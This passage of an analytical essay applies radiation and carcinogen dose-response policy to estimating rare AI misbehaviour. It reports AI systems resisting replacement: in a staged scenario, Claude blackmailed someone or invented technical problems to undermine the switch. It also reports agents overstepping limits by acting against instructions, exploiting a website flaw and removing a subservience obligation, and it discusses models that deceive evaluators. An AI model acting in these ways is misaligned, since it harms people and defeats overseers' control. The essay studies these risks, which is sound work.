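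One critic informally took a few steps of that search. They rewrote the scenario so that a company was switching a product feature from Claude Opus 4 to a competitor's model, a routine business decision. Claude blackmailed someone in only one of 30 answers, but in about half of them it tried to undermine the switch, for instance by inventing technical problems. The critic then removed instructions that encouraged the model to act as an agent, including one to consider what the situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. In ten new answers to one version of the scenario, Claude never tried to protect itself. If it still did so half the time, ten such answers in a row would occur about once in 1,000 tries. However, removing the same text from the original scenario did not stop the blackmail.

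A few lines of instructions can therefore have a large effect in one scenario and not in another. To estimate how often the misbehavior occurs in real use, researchers would need to know how often developers write such instructions and for what kinds of products. They could get that information from replayed conversations, but not from a staged scenario.

### What agents have done since

By late 2026, news reports had described real agents taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported in August that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorized actions online during a UK safety evaluation. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered six more incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September, including one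 in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) described three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic's agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying.

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed support the general warning from the staged experiments that agents with access to real systems may break rules without any malicious instruction. But none of the incidents was blackmail, and they took forms that the scenario didn't cover.

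A count of incidents doesn't provide a rate unless the number of sessions is also known. Parekh (2026), citing Axios, wrote in *AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior. If there were 30,000 episodes, the rate would be one in 100,000 over 3 billion agent sessions, but one in 1,000 over 30 million. Even with the number of sessions, the rate would cover only the episodes that someone noticed, and it would mix trivial rule-breaking with serious harm.

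### Situations that past use doesn't contain

Replay tests a new model only on situations that earlier users created, and some misbehavior is too rare to appear in them. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. They suggest oversampling the riskier conversations and then correcting for the bias, which would be importance sampling applied to prompts instead of answers.

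Other misbehavior depends on something missing from the old conversations. A new model may be able to send payments or run for a week without supervision. No earlier conversation would show what it does with those abilities, so oversampling can't help. Misbehavior that builds up over many turns is also hard to reach, since replay normally tests a single reply to a history that the previous model wrote. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they studied ordinary chat, where a model has little reason to carry out a plan over a long period.

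If a model misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it, replay helps by making the test harder to recognize, but the judge still has to notice the misbehavior. Williams and colleagues note that judges often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and that future models may reason less openly.

For a rare situation made up of familiar parts, a developer could combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose an agent reads email in one session in 100, and one in 10,000 of those sessions includes a message about replacing the model. If one in 1,000 of the sessions with such a message also reveals a compromising secret about the person responsible, the blackmail situation arises once in a billion sessions. The developer could multiply that frequency by the blackmail rate in a staged scenario, ideally one that leaves the model as many options as real work does. But a sample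 of 1.3 million sessions would include only about one with a replacement message. That is too few to measure how often secrets appear in such sessions, so the developer would have to assume they are as common there as in other email.

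## What to assume when the curve is unknown

Even a company that samples its model heavily and replays old conversations will find some rates of misbehavior too low to measure, so it has to assume something about the dose-response curve at those rates. The curve most likely to be true may not be the best one to act on while the true curve is unknown. People who argue about radiation often confuse the two. A scientist who expects a threshold below which radiation does no harm can still plan as if harm were proportional to dose, much as a homeowner buys insurance against a fire they think is unlikely.

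### The EPA's default

In *Notice of Availability of the Document Entitled Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advises its staff to start with what scientists know about a chemical, especially its mode of action, meaning the steps from its first contact with a cell to a tumor. If the evidence doesn't establish the mode of action, staff assume that risk is proportional to dose at low doses. The EPA chose this default because it would rather overstate a risk than understate it.

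Staff draw the line from a "point of departure", a dose near the bottom of the range where the data can support an estimate, rather than from the highest dose in the experiment. In a standard test with about 50 animals in each group, this dose usually gives tumors to an extra 1 to 10% of them. To allow for chance, staff generally use the lower 95% confidence limit on this dose instead of the best estimate. For example, if the best estimate of the dose that gives tumors to an extra 1% is 10 milligrams a day and the lower limit is 5, using the lower limit makes the line twice as steep.

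Drawing the line from a lower dose can make the estimate much more accurate. In the earlier example of a model with a careless and a malicious route to misbehavior, a line from the full dose overstated the rate at a 5% dose by a factor of 100. A line from the 20% dose gives 270 bad answers per million at the 5% dose, less than twice the true figure of 152. If a curve bends in only one direction, a lower starting point always brings the line closer to it, whether the line was too high or too low.

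EPA staff can depart from the straight line if they have enough data to establish the mode of action and conclude that it isn't linear at low doses. The chemical also shouldn't show signs of causing mutations directly. A curve that fits the tumor data well is not enough, because other curves usually fit about as well. An explanation like Cohen's for saccharin, in which a solid forms in rat urine only at very high doses, could justify a departure. If a chemical kills cells at high doses and causes mutations at low ones, staff can analyze the two processes separately.

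The strength of evidence needed to depart from a default assumption is partly a matter of policy. A National Research Council committee that advised the EPA in 1994 couldn't agree on a standard. Some members wanted to judge a departure both by its scientific plausibility and by whether it tended to protect public health when the science was uncertain. Others emphasized plausibility. The committee left the choice to the EPA.

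### The attempt to replace LNT

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the linear no-threshold (LNT) model and ALARA, a rule that requires nuclear plants, hospitals and other users of radioactive material to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are below the legal limits. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the order asserted that LNT and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results". One aim of the order was to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050. A rule's cost can be a good reason to change it, but it isn't evidence about how radiation causes cancer.

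The NRC published its proposed rule on July 15, 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described it as potentially the most significant revision of the commission's radiation standards since 1991. The NRC kept the linear model because it found no "consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative". It also considered setting a fixed limit below which no precautions would be needed, but concluded that scientists had not established a threshold to base one on. It cited a 2020 analysis that put any threshold at no more than 10 mSv, a fifth of the annual limit for workers.

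This reasoning dates back to at least 1991, when the NRC said that scientists had not firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer, and adopted LNT as a matter of policy. In 2021, the NRC rejected three petitions that relied heavily on hormesis to argue for abandoning the model. In a vote on the petitions, one commissioner wrote that the agency should not weaken its protections without "convincing scientific evidence that low doses of radiation are not harmful".

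The 2026 proposal puts less of the burden of proof on those who want weaker protections. It would replace ALARA with set requirements at particular doses, such as training for workers who might receive more than 1 mSv a year and individual monitoring above 5 mSv. The annual limits of 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public would generally stay, though the NRC could allow higher ones in some cases. Below the worker limit, a company could decline to add protection by showing that it would cost too much. The NRC suggests $5,200 per person-rem (10 mSv to one person) as an example threshold.

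The shape of the curve still matters under this rule. A cost of $5,200 per person-rem is $520,000 per person-sievert. At 5 deaths per 100 person-sieverts, the figure used earlier for fatal cancer, that comes to $10.4 million per death prevented. If the true risk at low doses were a tenth of that, the same protection would cost $104 million per death prevented.

### Critics on both sides

In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, says the NRC was right to keep LNT but wrong to drop ALARA. He expects workers and the public to receive more radiation so that the industry can save money. Former EPA staff went further in the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026),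 calling the changes "deeply flawed" and asking the NRC to redo or abandon them.

NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the commission was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). Companies could also keep their current programs. But existing limits don't explain why doses are so low. Workers in INWORKS received about 18 mGy on average over their entire careers, while the limit allows 50 mSv every year. If risk rises in a straight line with dose, ten years at the limit would add 2.5 percentage points to a worker's risk of fatal cancer, so it matters a lot how far doses rise once companies no longer have to keep them as low as they reasonably can.

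Critics of over-caution also have a reasonable argument. Seel and Stein, in *How to Regulate Radiation Exposure*, argue that the alternatives to LNT are no easier to prove than LNT itself, so regulators should change how they manage the risk instead of debating the model. They note that the EPA also assumes a straight-line relationship between dose and risk for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia, but sets maximum concentrations without trying to reduce exposure to zero. In their view, ALARA has led companies to spend money on reductions unlikely to prevent even one cancer. Their claim that doses too low to have an observable effect need no regulation is less convincing, because an effect too small for a study to detect could still be worth preventing if the precaution is cheap.

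In *Don't scrap ALARA—modernize it*, Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026) separate the two questions most clearly. LNT is a hypothesis about the curve, while ALARA is a way of making decisions that can be used with any curve. With a threshold curve, for instance, a company following ALARA would stop reducing doses at the threshold. They recommend comparing costs and benefits under several plausible curves, because relying on LNT alone can bias decisions toward caution.

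The rule is still a proposal. In July, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that supports nuclear power, listed December 31, 2026 as the planned date for the final version. By September, its list gave the date as February 17, 2027. The group supports keeping LNT but has concerns about other parts of the proposal, as McGuire explains.

### When errors have unequal costs

The usual argument for a cautious default is that wrongly assuming safety is worse than wrongly assuming danger. Suppose the company with 600 bad examples among 600,000 has a model that will give a billion answers before a new version replaces it. Each extra misaligned answer would do $100 of harm on average, since users ignore most of them but a few do serious damage. Removing the bad examples and retraining would cost $1 million.

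The straight line from the insecure-code experiment predicts 200 extra bad answers per million. The logarithmic line, with a background rate of one in a million, predicts about 0.012 per million.

| True curve | Extra harm if the company releases now | Cost if it retrains first |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $20 million | $1 million |
| Logarithmic line | About $1,200 | $1 million |

Let q be the probability that the straight line is right, and assume that retraining would remove all the extra harm. The expected harm from releasing now is about q × $20 million, so retraining is the better choice if q is above 5%. More generally, if a precaution costs C and prevents harm H, it is worth taking when

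q > C/H.

A company that is 90% confident in the logarithmic line should still retrain, because a 10% chance of $20 million in harm is worse than a certain cost of $1 million.

But false alarms also cost money, and the straight line produces many of them because it predicts some harm from any dose above zero. If the company retrains for 50 suspected causes like this one and only one is real, it spends $50 million to prevent $20 million of harm. The probability q has to reflect how often such suspicions are right.

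Delay can also do harm. The NRC argues that excessive caution about very low doses may do more damage than the radiation because it holds back nuclear power. Seel and Stein add that replacement energy sources have their own risks. Similarly, if a language model is delayed, users may keep using an older one. Suppose the old model gives 500 bad answers per million and the new one, even without retraining, gives 200. Every 100 million answers from the old model during the delay would then include 30,000 more bad answers than the new model would have given, which adds $3 million to the cost of retraining.

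The company can also test before it decides. Suppose it could collect and grade 15,000 answers for $20,000, and would retrain if any were misaligned. If the straight line is right, the test has a 95% chance of finding at least one misaligned answer. With q at 10%, testing first has an expected cost of about $230,000, which accounts for the chance of missing the problem and the small chance of a false alarm. Retraining immediately costs $1 million, and releasing without a test has an expected cost of $2 million.

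### Does a straight line suit language models?

A straight line is cautious only if the true curve lies below it. This may often be the case for emergent misalignment on the standard questions, where the rate tends to stay near zero until most of the data is bad. It was not the case when Dubiński and colleagues asked for a Python string, because 20% insecure code produced nearly as much misalignment as 90%. Backdoors are another exception if the dose is the share of bad documents, since the number of bad documents matters more. The company would also have to choose a unit of dose, because counting bad examples instead of measuring their share raised its predicted rate a hundredfold.

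The line also predicts only how often misbehavior occurs. In its 1991 standards, the NRC assumed that the severity of a cancer doesn't depend on the dose that caused it. We have no reason to assume the same of language models, since a small amount of subtle bad data may cause different misbehavior from a large amount of obvious bad data. Suppose a strong case says in 20% of its answers that AI should enslave humanity, and each such answer does $1 of harm because nobody acts on it. A weak case writes a hidden security hole in 0.02% of its answers, and each hole does $10,000 of harm. The weak case misbehaves a thousandth as often but does ten times as much harm per answer on average, $2 rather than 20 cents. Its misbehavior is also harder for a judge to recognize.

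AI researchers can often take measurements instead of assuming a straight line, which is the best reason not to rely on one. Radiation scientists can't feasibly measure effects at the lowest doses, but an AI company can fine-tune models on 10%, 1% and 0.1% bad data and sample thousands of answers from each. It can then draw the line from the lowest dose that the data support, as the EPA does.

Suppose 10,000 answers from a model trained on 1% bad data contain no misbehavior. Its misbehavior rate is then below 0.03% with 95% confidence. A straight line from that bound to zero puts the rate for the company's own model, trained on 0.1% bad data, below 0.003%, compared with 0.02% on the original line from 100%. Confirming the lower figure directly would take about 100,000 answers with no misbehavior. The company needs only a tenth as many if it assumes that the curve doesn't rise above the line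 between zero and 1%, a much smaller assumption than a straight line all the way from 100%.

Such experiments take little compute for fine-tuning, but repeating a large model's entire training at several doses would take a great deal. A developer would probably use smaller models and assume that the results hold for the large one, which is risky because fine-tuning on the same insecure code misaligned some models and not others. The developer would also need several training runs at each dose, since the outcome can vary between runs.

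### What should justify a departure

A company can also use the unequal-costs argument to decide how much evidence it needs before it assumes a lower risk than the straight line predicts. In the example, retraining is worthwhile until q, the company's confidence in the line, falls below 5%. If q starts at 50%, the company needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if the line is wrong as if it is right. The sample of 15,000 answers is strong enough if all of them are clean. If retraining cost $10 million, the company could release at any q below 50%, so it would need hardly any further evidence. This standard of proof depends on both plausibility and the cost of being wrong, which the members of the 1994 committee weighed differently.

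The clean answers should include responses to prompts that resemble the suspected bad data, which for the insecure-code models means coding formats as well as casual questions. Researchers have better grounds for departing from the default assumption if they also understand why a small dose does less harm and have checked that a remedy for the strong case removes about the same share of misbehavior at lower doses.

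Less evidence should be enough to assume a higher risk than the line predicts. If two training runs with 5% bad data both give more misaligned answers than the line predicts, the company should use the higher rate even if it can't explain the difference. If the model in the strong case misbehaves in nearly every answer, the effect may be saturated, as it was in the mice with skin tumors, so the company should build a weaker case before drawing any line.

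All of this depends on the judge recognizing bad answers. If the judge catches only one in ten, the company needs about 150,000 apparently clean answers instead of 15,000 to reject the same rate. If the judge misses the behavior entirely, as it might with a skillful lie, apparently clean answers are not evidence against the line, however many the company collects.
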